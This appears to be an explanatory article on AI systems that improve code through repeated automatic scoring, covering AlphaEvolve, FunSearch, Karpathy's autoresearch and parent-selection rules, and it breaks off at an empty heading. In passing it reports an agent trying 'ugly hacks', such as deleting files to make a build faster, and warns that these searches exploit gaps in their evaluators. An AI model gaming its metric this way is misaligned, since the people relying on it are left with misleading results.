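# AI systems that improve code by repeated automatic scoring: how autonomous they are, what they search, and how far to trust their reported results

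## How a loop of proposing, running and scoring programs works

Some AI systems improve a computer program by trial and error. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, writes a changed version of the program. Ordinary software then runs that version and scores it, and the model bases its next attempts on the versions that score best. The cycle can repeat thousands of times without anyone reading the code in between. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) made the method widely known, and people now apply it to open problems in mathematics, to the software that assigns jobs to machines in data centres, and to the code that trains language models.

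### The parts of the loop

A person has to supply a task description, a starting program and an evaluator. The task description states the goal in ordinary language. The starting program has to run, but it need not be any good. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes the starting program as typically naive, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) allows one-line functions that return a constant. The evaluator is an automatic procedure f that runs a candidate x (one version of the program) and returns a score f(x), sometimes with error messages or other feedback. Higher scores are better by convention.

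The other parts are a language model that proposes edits, a rule for what to keep, and a budget that limits the search's proposals, tokens, money, evaluations or hours. The harness, which is the fixed code around the model, connects all the parts and stores earlier candidates in an archive.

```
archive = [(start, f(start))]
while budget remains:
    parent, examples = choose(archive)
    prompt = build(task, parent, examples)
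    candidate = model(prompt)
    score, feedback = f(candidate)
    archive = keep(archive, candidate, score, feedback)
return the highest-scoring candidate in archive
```

Each pass through the indented lines makes one proposal. A run is one complete search, from the starting program to the end of the budget. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same scheme formally. The evaluator maps a candidate x to a score s(x) and by-products a(x), such as logs. Each step adds one entry to the archive, and the aim is to maximize the best score in the archive after T steps.

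Systems differ mostly in how they implement the functions that these eight lines leave open. If `keep` retains only the best candidate so far, the loop is plain hill climbing; if it retains many, `choose` can return to an older, worse program with a promising idea in it. The model may return a whole new program or a patch. AlphaEvolve usually asks for a patch, written as blocks of code to find and blocks to put in their place. One call to `f` may take seconds, or about 100 hours of computing in the heaviest cases that Novikov and colleagues consider feasible. Budgets are hard to compare because they are set in different units. Liu and colleagues allow 100 iterations, while Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, allow $20 per problem, which paid for between 500 and 800 proposals when they ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve.

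The loop can work even when most proposals are wrong, because the evaluator filters out the failures. But the evaluator is also the loop's only way to judge a program, so the loop favors programs that raise f even when they don't do what the person wanted.

### Two circles by hand

One example task is to place two non-overlapping circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The invented run below keeps a candidate only if it scores higher than the current best.

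| Candidate | Centres | Radius of each | Distance between centres | Sum of radii | Evaluator's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | (0.25, 0.5), (0.75, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Valid, score 0.5 |
| Proposal 1 | (0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.566 | 0.6 | Overlap, rejected |
| Proposal 2 | (0.28, 0.28), (0.72, 0.72) | 0.28 | 0.622 | 0.56 | Valid, kept |
| Proposal 3 | Opposite corners, touching | 0.2929 | 0.5858 | 0.5858 | Valid, kept |

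The starting program sets the circles side by side, where they already touch each other and the walls. Proposal 1 rightly places them along the diagonal, which is longer than the side, but makes them too big. The program reports 0.6, but the evaluator finds the centres only 0.566 apart and gives the candidate no credit for the reported 0.6. If the feedback includes the size of the overlap, the next prompt can pass it to the model, and the obvious fix is a smaller radius.

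Proposal 3 solves for the radius exactly. Circles of radius r in opposite corners have centres at (r, r) and (1−r, 1−r), which lie √2(1−2r) apart. They touch when that distance equals 2r, so the sum of the radii is 2r = √2/(1+√2) = 2−√2, about 0.586. Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, an online table of records, lists the same value, 0.585786437626.

No further proposal can beat Proposal 3. Let s be the sum of the radii. Because both circles fit in the square, their centres differ by at most 1−s horizontally and at most 1−s vertically, so they are at most √2(1−s) apart. Because the circles do not overlap, the centres are at least s apart. Hence s ≤ √2(1−s), which rearranges to s ≤ √2/(1+√2). The loop never produces a proof like this. It would keep trying programs after Proposal 3 without improving the score, and the scores alone would not show whether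 it had reached the maximum or was stuck below it.

The optimum is not unique either. One circle of radius 0.5 with a small one of radius 0.086 in a corner gives the same sum of radii, so two quite different programs can get the same score.

### The 26-circle task

With 26 circles the problem becomes hard, and it has turned into a standard test for these systems. A candidate program must output 26 centres (xᵢ, yᵢ) and 26 positive radii rᵢ that maximise the sum of the rᵢ, subject to two conditions:

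- every circle lies inside the square: rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1−rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1−rᵢ;
- no two circles overlap: (xᵢ−xⱼ)² + (yᵢ−yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ+rⱼ)² for every pair.

Each circle has four wall conditions and each of the 325 pairs has one condition, for a total of 429 inequalities. The evaluator runs the program, tests the inequalities and adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve's checking function, which Gideoni and colleagues reprint, loops over the pairs and then the circles, and returns "false" at the first violation.

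Computers round their arithmetic, so some evaluators accept very small violations of the constraints. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, report that OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, tolerates errors up to 10⁻⁶ and ShinkaEvolve up to 10⁻⁷, while AlphaEvolve tolerates none. A tolerance slightly changes the problem, which matters on this task because the scores they list for ThetaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, 2.63598308 and 2.63598283, differ by only a quarter of a millionth. They treat the zero-tolerance version as the formal task and shrink their circles slightly to satisfy it.

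A common starting program puts one circle in the middle, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in an outer ring (only 25 of the 26 circles), then scales the radii down until nothing overlaps. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reprints this program from OpenEvolve. The programs that a run produces are very different. For example, one in *EvoAlloc* (2026) tries five layouts, shuffles each for up to 35,000 steps, refines the positions and then computes the best radii for them. The loop is therefore searching for a program that itself searches for a packing.

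Before AlphaEvolve, the best published sum of radii for 26 disks packed in a unit square was 2.634. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and Packomania's table of August 2026 lists 2.635983. Nobody knows whether that is the maximum. Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, proved that no packing can exceed 2.7169. The gap between that bound and the best known sum is about forty times the gain since 2.634.

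Sander (2026) published a log of a complete run on tasks of this type in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*. The harness is about 400 lines of Python, and the targets were twelve different numbers of circles, including 26. The model made 14 proposals overnight on a home computer, at a cost of $27.72. The harness kept eight and rejected five, and the remaining one contained no usable code. The combined score rose from 59.39 to 59.98, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first five proposals.

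Sander's main result is ten new Packomania records, for between 101 and 114 circles. But the paper's table shows that the starting program had already beaten all ten old records before the model proposed anything. Most of the old records were also easy to beat, because eight were lower than the 5.2616 that Packomania listed in August for 100 circles, and anyone can turn a packing of 100 circles into one of 101 or more by adding tiny circles in the gaps. The loop itself added about one per cent to the combined score.

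### Neighbouring methods

In one-shot code generation, the model writes a single program from the task description as its answer. Independent sampling repeats this many times and keeps the best result. Gideoni and colleagues sampled 2,000 programs for a problem this way. An evaluator scores the programs, but the model never sees the results, so earlier programs don't influence later ones. Their second method shows the model three earlier programs with their scores, picked at random from those that ran without error. This counts as a loop because earlier results shape later proposals, even though the scores don't affect which programs the model is shown.

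Hyperparameter tuning also scores many versions of a program, but it searches over settings that a person has listed in advance, such as a learning rate between 0.05 and 0.3. A loop that edits code can add new settings. Novikov and colleagues print the edits behind AlphaEvolve's faster method for multiplying 4×4 matrices. The original code had two settings to tune, and the edits added eleven more, which control features that the original lacked, including a penalty that pulls the numbers in the solution towards whole and half values. The same edits also changed the range of the learning rate, which is ordinary tuning. A loop that changed only constants would be an expensive way to tune hyperparameters.

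Reinforcement learning uses scores to change the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds. AlphaEvolve doesn't change the weights, and stores what it finds in the archive. ThetaEvolve can run the loop shown in the pseudocode and do reinforcement learning at the same time. At each step it picks 32 parents, generates 16 new programs from each, and can use the scores as rewards for training the model, with small negative rewards for failures (−0.4 for a reply that contains no edit, −0.1 for circles that overlap). Wang and colleagues found that the trained model then made faster progress than the original, including on problems it wasn't trained on.

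Many agents revise their work without a numerical score. Liu and colleagues cite Reflexion and Self-Refine, two methods that put a model's own written criticism into its next prompt. *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) comes closer to the definition but still falls outside it, because f plays no part until the final pick. It evolves packings of 26 circles over 50 rounds, selecting them by a number based on the models' confidence in their own output rather than on an evaluator's result. At the end, it draws 128 candidates from the pool and reports the highest score, 2.635896, which is a little above AlphaEvolve's and impressive for a search that never measured a packing.

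### Ancestry

Researchers were evolving programs by score long before language models existed. In genetic programming, which John Koza's 1992 book of that name did much to establish, the harness holds a population of small programs, often stored as trees of operations, and scores each on test cases. It makes new programs by swapping random branches between two good scorers or by altering one at random. Gideoni and colleagues trace the term "code evolution" to work in this field from at least as early as 1999. The method's main weakness was that a random change to a working program usually breaks it. Automatic program repair narrowed the task to fixing existing programs. GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, started with a real program that had a known bug. It deleted statements, or copied and swapped statements from elsewhere in the code, and scored each variant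 by the tests it passed.

Language models replaced random edits with informed ones. A model trained on a great deal of code tends to propose changes that run, and it can use a task description, an error message or a previous score, which a random swap of program branches cannot. *Evolution through Large Models*, published in 2022 by Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI, used a model trained on records of code changes to mutate Python programs that build simple walking robots. It kept the populations, selection and scoring of earlier methods. FunSearch followed the next year.

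### Four questions for any such system

Two systems can fit the eight lines of pseudocode and have little else in common, so four questions help to tell them apart. The first is what the system may change. In the circle task, the model can rewrite the entire program but not the square, the number of circles or the evaluator. The second is who decides. Somebody chose the problem and wrote f, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The third is what the score measures. For circles, it is the quantity in the problem statement, within a tolerance, but a score on a sample of test questions only estimates the ability that people care about. Some programs also score well by exploiting gaps in the evaluator. The fourth is whether the gain is real. A real gain would survive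 a repeat of the run and a stricter check, and would come from the loop rather than from the starting program or a weak earlier record.

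## Loops that keep one current best version

The simplest harness does plain hill climbing: it always edits the best program it has, keeps the change if the score rises and reverts it if not. Let H be the history, meaning the starting program and every candidate scored since. The rule for picking the next program to edit is then

```
parent = argmax f(x) over all x in H
```

where argmax means the x that gives f its largest value. Programmers call such a search greedy, because it never accepts a worse score now for the chance of a better one later. It hardly needs an archive: one current version and an undo command are enough. The best score can also never go down, so a chart of it climbs in steps however good or bad the proposals are. The staircase comes from the rule and is no evidence that the model understands the problem.

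A loop that keeps only the current best version can get stuck. Suppose that a neural network scores 70. Adding a layer alone lowers the score to 69, and raising the learning rate alone lowers it to 69.5, but doing both would raise it to 72. A greedy loop that makes one change at a time rejects each change and never tries the combination. The current program is then a local optimum, meaning that no single change improves it, though a combination of changes would.

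A language model has no fixed step size, since it can add a layer and raise the learning rate in a single edit. Whether the search gets stuck therefore depends on p, the probability that the next proposal beats the current best. If p stayed constant, the next improvement would take 1/p proposals on average. But p tends to shrink as the program improves, and once 1/p is much larger than the number of proposals left in the budget, the search is effectively stuck.

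### Autoresearch

The best-known loop of this kind comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, sets a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. The training code is a cut-down version of Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a package for building a small chatbot from scratch. Three files matter:

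- `prepare.py` downloads the training text, builds the tokenizer (which cuts text into chunks for the model) and contains the evaluator. It stays fixed.
- `train.py` holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop, in about 630 lines by the count of Garry's List. The agent may change anything in it.
- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English. A person writes and revises it.

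The agent first runs `train.py` unchanged to get a baseline. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes the loop that follows. The agent edits the file, commits the edit to Git (the standard tool for storing versions of code), trains a model for five minutes and records the score. It keeps the commit if the score improved and otherwise goes back to the previous version. Because the agent judges each edit on a single five-minute run, it can keep or reject an edit by chance.

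The system has almost no harness. A person opens an ordinary coding agent such as Claude or Codex in the folder and points it to `program.md`, and the agent runs the loop itself. The greedy rule is therefore an instruction that the model follows, whereas most other systems enforce it in code. The passage that Verdent reprints from `program.md` also includes an instruction not to stop and ask whether to continue, because the human "might be asleep". Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour and 100 in a night.

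Because the model runs the loop, it can also do more than the file asks. In August 2026 Prime Intellect compared frontier models on a similar task and gave them a slightly wrong estimate of the random variation between runs in `program.md`. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself.

The score is val_bpb, short for validation bits per byte. Lower is better, so the argmax in the rule becomes an argmin. A language model reads text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability q to the token that actually came next, that token costs −log₂ q bits: one bit for q = 1/2, four bits for q = 1/16. The evaluator adds up these costs over about 21 million tokens of text that the model did not train on, and divides by the length of that text in bytes:

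```
val_bpb = (sum of −log2 q over all tokens) / (number of bytes)
```

Dividing the loss by the number of bytes makes the score independent of how the tokenizer splits the text. For example, "the" followed by a space is four bytes. If one model reads them as a single token and gives it probability 1/16, its loss is four bits. If another reads them as two tokens and gives each probability 1/4, its loss is two bits per token, or four in total. The loss per token differs, but both models score one bit per byte. A byte of plain text is eight bits, so a score of 1.0 means the model predicts well enough to compress the text to an eighth of its size.

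On a single GPU, autoresearch runs into the dead ends expected from the rule. *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), written for the cloud-computing project SkyPilot, describes the one-GPU agent as stuck in greedy hill-climbing. With 16 GPUs, the agent could try a dozen edits in each five-minute wave, which made it easier to find changes that only work together. The extra GPUs mostly save time, though, since an agent with one GPU could spend an hour running the same dozen edits one after another before choosing among them.

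### The five-minute limit

Without some limit on computation, a bigger model or a longer training run would nearly always win. Under the five-minute limit, a larger network may learn more from each training step but completes fewer steps, so the loop keeps it only if the gain per step outweighs the lost steps. Karpathy gives two advantages of the limit. Scores stay comparable when the agent changes the model's size, its architecture or the batch size (the amount of text the model processes per step), and the search finds the best model that the user's own machine can train in that time.

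The second advantage is also a restriction, because the loop favors whatever works best with the amount of computing that one machine can do in five minutes. Suppose that version B starts more slowly than version A and overtakes it after eight minutes on a certain GPU. A loop with a five-minute limit rejects B, even though it would keep B if the limit were ten minutes. It would also keep B on a GPU twice as fast, which does ten minutes' worth of training in five. Karpathy acknowledges that people with different hardware therefore cannot compare their results.

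In an early run, the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments. Garry's List reproduces the labels on the kept changes, and the first after the baseline halves the batch from about 524,000 to 262,000 tokens, with the remark "more steps". Smaller batches let the model update more often within the time limit. A month earlier, Karpathy had made the opposite change on a much larger model, and it also worked there. In *Leaderboard*, his log of nanochat training records, he explains that he doubled the batch from half a million tokens to a million because bigger models prefer larger batches.

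Slower hardware further changes which techniques help. The New Guard ran 127 experiments on a laptop GPU with a third of the memory that Karpathy's setup assumes. Every sophisticated technique made the score worse, and only making the model faster helped. This is probably because the laptop completes so few training steps in five minutes that a technique's benefits can't make up for the time it takes.

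### Karpathy's two-day run

The result that made autoresearch famous came from "a private version of autoresearch", according to Karpathy's log, which he ran on a 12-layer nanochat model. Fortune (2026) reports that 20 of 700 experiments over two days produced improvements. That is one success in 35, compared with one in five or six in the run of 83, although the two runs started from different programs. The private version ran roughly 15 experiments an hour, slightly more than the public version's 12.

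Karpathy then applied the changes to a depth-24 model and entered it on nanochat's "time to GPT-2" leaderboard. Time to GPT-2 is the number of hours a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

| Date (2026) | Hours | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Baseline, depth 24 |
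| 2 February | 2.91 | Less precise, faster arithmetic; depth 26 |
| 5 February | 2.76 | Batch doubled to a million tokens |
| 3 March | 2.02 | Different training text; depth 24 |
| 9 March | 1.80 | Changes found by autoresearch |

He did measure the larger model again. Seven training runs of the 2.02-hour version had averaged a CORE score of 0.2571, barely above GPT-2's, and three of them had scored below GPT-2. Five runs with the new changes averaged 0.2690, higher than the best of those seven. The agent had selected its edits by validation loss on the small model, so these runs tested them on a different model size and by a different measure. The results are good evidence that the changes together help at depth 24.

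The time saving comes partly from Karpathy's decision to use the improved recipe to shorten training rather than raise quality. The recipe needs less text to reach the same quality, so he cut the training text by 8.4 per cent, from 9.5 tokens per model parameter to 8.7. He stopped there because the validation score, at 0.71808, was by then only just better than the old version's 0.71854. Total time fell by 10.9 per cent, so if the number of parameters stayed the same, the other two or three percentage points came from faster processing.

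The log has only one entry for the whole bundle of 20 changes. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which paraphrases Karpathy's announcement, describes the gains as additive, meaning that each change still helped on top of the others. But the five runs at depth 24 cannot show which changes carried over to that depth, or whether a few of them did harm. Those runs also used the same training text and the same kind of GPU as the version they beat. Karpathy repeated the final training, which takes much less compute than the two-day search, but did not repeat the search, so this record doesn't show how much improvement a second search would have found.

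The table also shows a larger gain from new training text, which a contributor called ddudek had suggested. It saved 0.74 hours, more than three times the 0.22 hours saved by autoresearch. The agent in the public version could not have made that change, because it may not edit the file that prepares the data. Still, autoresearch's 11 per cent gain is large for code that an expert had already tuned by hand. Karpathy has since reported a second round that cut the time to 1.65 hours, after he told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a similar speed contest.

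METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists the nanochat result among "anecdotes about autonomous contributions" to AI research. That description seems fair because the result, though well documented, comes from a single search run by unpublished code.

### Ordinary software

The loop needs only a file to edit and a number to improve, and programmers soon tried it on code unrelated to language models. According to the engineering blog of Shopify, the online-shop company, one of its engineers used the loop on Polaris, the company's library of interface components, which took 19.1 seconds to build. The loop did better than his first attempt, in which he asked an agent to speed up the build in one go and the result didn't build.

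Two of the agent's useful finds were unnecessary work. The build compiled every component before handing over to a tool that compiled them again from source, and one step processed 580 files when only 105 needed it. The agent also tried "ugly hacks", such as removing a lot of files, which makes a build faster. The engineer reports a build 65 per cent faster, then says he threw the hacks away. He gives no time in seconds for the remaining version, so some of the 65 per cent improvement may have been lost when he removed them.

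Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used the same method on Liquid, the engine he created in 2005 to turn templates into web pages. Willison (2026), in *Shopify/liquid*, describes an evaluator script that ran the project's 974 tests and then timed the code. About 120 experiments led to 93 commits, which together cut the time for reading and rendering templates on the benchmark by 53 per cent and the number of objects created in memory by 61 per cent.

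Most of the changes are small. One replaced the pattern matching that splits a template into pieces with a direct search for single bytes, which reduced reading time by about 12 per cent. Another stored the text form of every whole number from 0 to 999 in advance, which avoided creating 267 objects each time the benchmark rendered its templates. A shop whose pages show few small numbers would gain less from this second change. Lütke wrote that the result was "probably somewhat overfit", though he also saw "absolutely amazing ideas" in it. Willison found the gain impressive for a codebase that hundreds of people had worked on over 20 years. He gave much of the credit to the tests and thinks the experiment would have been impossible without them.

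Lütke submitted the work as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the official code. The changes did not reach users quickly. NewReleases' *gems liquid 5.12.0* does not list them among the March 2026 version's changes, and ecosyste.ms, which tracks software releases, showed no newer version by about mid-June. The effect on Shopify's own shops is also hard to guess, because Shopify's developer documentation describes Liquid's filtering there as running in Rust, while Lütke's agent improved Ruby code.

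In April, the developer jg-rp (2026), in *Another template tokenizer implementation*, independently tested one part of the work, the code that splits templates into pieces. On a Mac Mini, the official version took 376 microseconds and the one from Lütke's pull request took 219, so the gain was real on a machine and in a test that Lütke had not chosen. But jg-rp's own version, which used the same byte-searching functions, took 196, so the loop had found the right idea without making the best use of it. The loop's version also depended on YJIT, an optional compiler that speeds up Ruby. With YJIT switched off, it was no faster than the pattern matching in Liquid 5.6.0, while jg-rp's version was faster.

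## Loops that evolve a population of programs

In the neural-network example, the greedy loop threw away the version that scored 69.5, although one more edit would have raised it to 72. A harness that keeps many programs can return to such a version later. But it also uses part of its budget to edit programs that are worse than the best one, and most of those edits never lead to an improvement.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, built FunSearch on this idea. A person writes most of the program as a fixed skeleton, and the model rewrites one function inside it. One task was the cap set problem, which involves finding the largest set of points on a grid with three positions along each dimension such that no three points lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). The skeleton adds points one at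 a time, and the evolved function determines which point to try next. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, labelled v0 and v1 from worse to better, followed by the header of v2, whose body the model writes. The model was small and fast, and the search used about a million proposals. In eight dimensions, only 4 of 140 runs found the record set of 512 points.

AlphaEvolve, its successor, relaxed most of FunSearch's limits. Novikov and colleagues list the differences:

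| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that changes | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, any language |
| Cost of one evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips at once |
| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small; larger ones didn't help | Large; stronger ones help |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, results, instructions, background |
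| Scores | One | One or several |

### One candidate's way through AlphaEvolve

The white paper illustrates the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier. The user puts the comment lines `EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `EVOLVE-BLOCK-END` around each piece of code that the model may change, which in this example is the network and its training settings. The scoring function stays outside these lines.

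To begin a cycle, the harness picks a parent program from its archive, which Novikov and colleagues call the program database, and other programs to serve as examples. In the illustration, the example program is a plain network that classifies 79.6 per cent of images correctly and has an average score of 0.513. The parent has three residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them), classifies 86.2 per cent correctly and has an average score of 0.624. The prompt contains the code and scores of both programs, the rules for writing a patch and a request for a new idea. Users can add equations or papers. The model can also write extra instructions for later prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these "meta prompts" in a separate database.

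The harness then calls one of two models. In the white paper's experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied large numbers of quick proposals, and the slower, stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. In the illustration, the model's reply contains two patches. One replaces the three blocks with six, with the explanation that three are too few. The other replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the network's weights slightly at each step.

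The evaluator runs next and can work in stages. A small first test catches programs that crash, and only candidates that do well on the easier tests go on to harder ones. If a quick test takes one minute, the full test takes an hour, and 80 of 100 candidates fail the quick test, staging takes 1,300 minutes of computing instead of 6,000. The drawback, as with autoresearch's five-minute limit, is that staging drops any candidate that looks weak on the small test but would have won on the full one. A separate model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, and the harness can treat its grade as another score.

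Novikov and colleagues give no score for the six-block network. Suppose it averages 0.61, slightly below its parent, because a deeper network needs a different learning rate. AlphaEvolve can still store the program with its scores, and a later cycle may select it as a parent and correct the learning rate.

For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve varied this cycle by evolving search programs that each had a fixed time limit, for example 1,000 seconds, and started from the best construction found so far. Early winners were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at fine-tuning. A program's score therefore depends on when it is run, because later programs start from better constructions. The final record can result from a whole chain of programs, so running the last one alone from a random start may not reproduce it.

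### AlphaEvolve's ablations

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the results get. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks: finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

| Version | What changed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The model always edits the starting program | Both |
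| No context | The prompt leaves out background on the problem | Both |
| Small model only | One small model replaces the mix | Matrices |
| No full-file evolution | The model may change only the loss function | Matrices |
| No meta prompts | The model writes no instructions for itself | Matrices |

The paper plots the average of three runs for each version and concludes that every part contributes a significant improvement. The "no evolution" result is good evidence that the model does better when it builds on earlier programs. But the test doesn't show that a population is necessary, because none of the versions keeps only the best program. The small-model test shows that the mix of models beats the small model alone, but without a run that used only the large model, it doesn't show whether the mix beats the large model too.

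In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared loops that evolve a population of programs with a greedy loop and found that neither was universally superior.

### AlphaEvolve as a cloud service

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a customer must supply a problem description of at most 5,000 characters, a starting program with marked blocks, and the evaluator. Google's servers generate candidate programs, and the customer's own software fetches each one, runs the evaluator on it and sends back the scores, with optional remarks for later prompts.

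The customer also sets the budget. The default is 100 candidates, far below the thousands in the white paper, and the maximum is 100,000 candidates or seven days. Google recommends code of no more than 4,000 to 5,000 lines and scores that vary continuously, because pass-or-fail scores give the search too little guidance. Customers can mix two models in chosen proportions. If they don't choose a model, searches created since 26 October 2026 use Gemini 4 Argon.

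Building the evaluator is the hard part. InfoQ (2026) warns that customers must measure every property they care about, because the search will exploit whatever the evaluator leaves out, for example by producing fast code with errors the tests don't catch.

### Rules for choosing the next parent

Novikov and colleagues describe the program database's algorithm only as inspired by two older methods, MAP-Elites and islands. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source alternative, criticises their white paper for giving so few technical details. The exact rules below therefore come from other systems. H is again the history of all scored programs.

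The smallest step away from greed is a top-K archive, from which the harness picks a parent at random:

```
parent = random choice from the K highest-scoring programs in H
```

K = 1 gives the greedy loop. A larger K helps less than one might expect, because the top ten programs are often near-copies of one another. OpenEvolve therefore adds an occasional random choice from the whole history:

```
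with probability 1 − ε:  parent = random choice from the top K
with probability ε:      parent = random choice from H
```

With ε = 0.1, one parent in ten can be any program in the history. Most programs in a long history are poor, so many of these choices are wasted.

FunSearch makes the odds depend on the score. It first groups together programs that have identical scores on every test input, so that a hundred copies of one idea count only once. It then picks group i, whose overall score is sᵢ, with probability

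```
Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)
```

The temperature T controls how strongly the rule favors high scores. If two groups score 70 and 69, the rule picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at T = 1 and almost always at T = 0.1. FunSearch lowers T towards zero as the population grows, then resets it and lowers it again. Within the chosen group, it is more likely to pick shorter programs.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps the best program of each type. The designer picks a few features, such as the length of the code and its running time, and divides their possible values into a grid. A new program competes only with the current occupant of its own cell:

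```
cell = type(candidate)
if grid[cell] is empty or f(candidate) > f(grid[cell]):
    grid[cell] = candidate
```

In the 26-circle task, a short program that scores 2.50 could survive this way even if fifty long programs score 2.63. The features determine what counts as a different type, and a poor choice of features preserves differences that don't matter. If the grid sorts programs by length, for example, two long programs with different ideas compete for one cell.

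Islands are separate populations of programs that evolve side by side and only occasionally exchange programs. In a single population, the descendants of one good program can quickly crowd out everything else. If this happens on one island, the others can still develop different programs. FunSearch starts every island with the same program. Every four hours, it deletes all programs on the half of the islands with the lowest best scores, and restarts each of those islands with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. The search therefore spends more time on the better islands and abandons those that are stuck.

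PUCT, a rule adapted from the game-playing system AlphaZero, treats the history as a family tree. To expand a program means to generate children from it. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use PUCT in their system TTT-Discover, which expands the programs with the highest priority:

```
priority(x) = Q(x) + c · range · P(x) · √(1 + N) / (1 + n(x))
```

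- Q(x) is the best score among x's children, or x's own score if it has none yet.
- P(x) depends on rank. Among m programs the best gets weight m, the next m−1 and the last 1, and the rule divides each weight by their sum.
- N is the number of expansions so far, and n(x) counts those of x and its descendants.
- "range" is the highest score in the archive minus the lowest, and c, which is 1 in TTT-Discover, sets the strength of the whole bonus.

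The bonus shrinks each time the harness expands x or one of its descendants, so programs that have been expanded less often move up in the ranking. AlphaZero uses an average for Q, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the maximum, because one good child is enough when the goal is to set a record.

The rule solves the neural-network example. Suppose that the harness has expanded the original once, and has stored both children:

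| Program | Own score | Q | P | n | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 69.5 | 3/6 | 1 | 69.85 |
| Higher learning rate | 69.5 | 69.5 | 2/6 | 0 | 69.97 |
| Extra layer | 69 | 69 | 1/6 | 0 | 69.24 |

The harness now expands the version with the higher learning rate, and a proposal to add a layer to it scores 72. Small details of the rule can change which program the harness edits. The version of PUCT that Gupta and colleagues tested includes a program's own score in Q along with its descendants' scores. Under that version, with the same c, the original program would get 70.35, and the harness would edit it again.

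### OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA

*OpenEvolve* (2025) announced the system of the same name within a week of AlphaEvolve's white paper. According to Gupta and colleagues, OpenEvolve picks parents by the top-K rule, with occasional random choices. It uses a MAP-Elites grid only to pick the other programs shown as examples in the prompt. It runs several islands and occasionally copies high-scoring programs between them.

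*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system designed to need fewer proposals. It has two main rules for choosing parents. One gives the program of rank r a probability proportional to r^(−α). With four programs and α = 1, the chances are 48, 24, 16 and 12 per cent. Setting α = 0 makes them equal, and a very large α gives hill climbing. The other rule multiplies a number that rises with the program's score relative to the median by 1/(1 + the number of its children), which favors programs that the search has rarely used as parents.

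ShinkaEvolve also tries to avoid evaluating the same program twice. Before evaluation, it converts each candidate's code to a list of numbers and compares it with those of earlier programs. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the candidate is meaningfully different. The harness also learns during the run which of several models to call. A model earns credit only when its candidate beats both the parent and the starting program. Credit grows faster than the gain, so one large improvement counts for more than several small ones. Every few generations, a model summarises what has worked so far and adds its advice to later prompts.

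GEPA evolves the written instructions of an AI system instead of program code. The paper that introduced it, *GEPA* (2025), warns that always choosing the best candidate often traps the search in a local optimum. GEPA therefore looks at each test question separately and picks parents in proportion to the number of questions on which they have the top score. In this invented case, A is the parent two times in three and B one time in three:

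| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.63 |

C has a much better average than B, but GEPA never picks C because it leads on no question. B may contain an instruction that A lacks. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which builds on GEPA, describes the rest of the step. A model reads a record of how the parent prompt handled a small batch of questions, then rewrites one part of the prompt to produce a child. The harness runs both on the same batch and fully evaluates the child only if it passes this check. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

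### Training the model during the search

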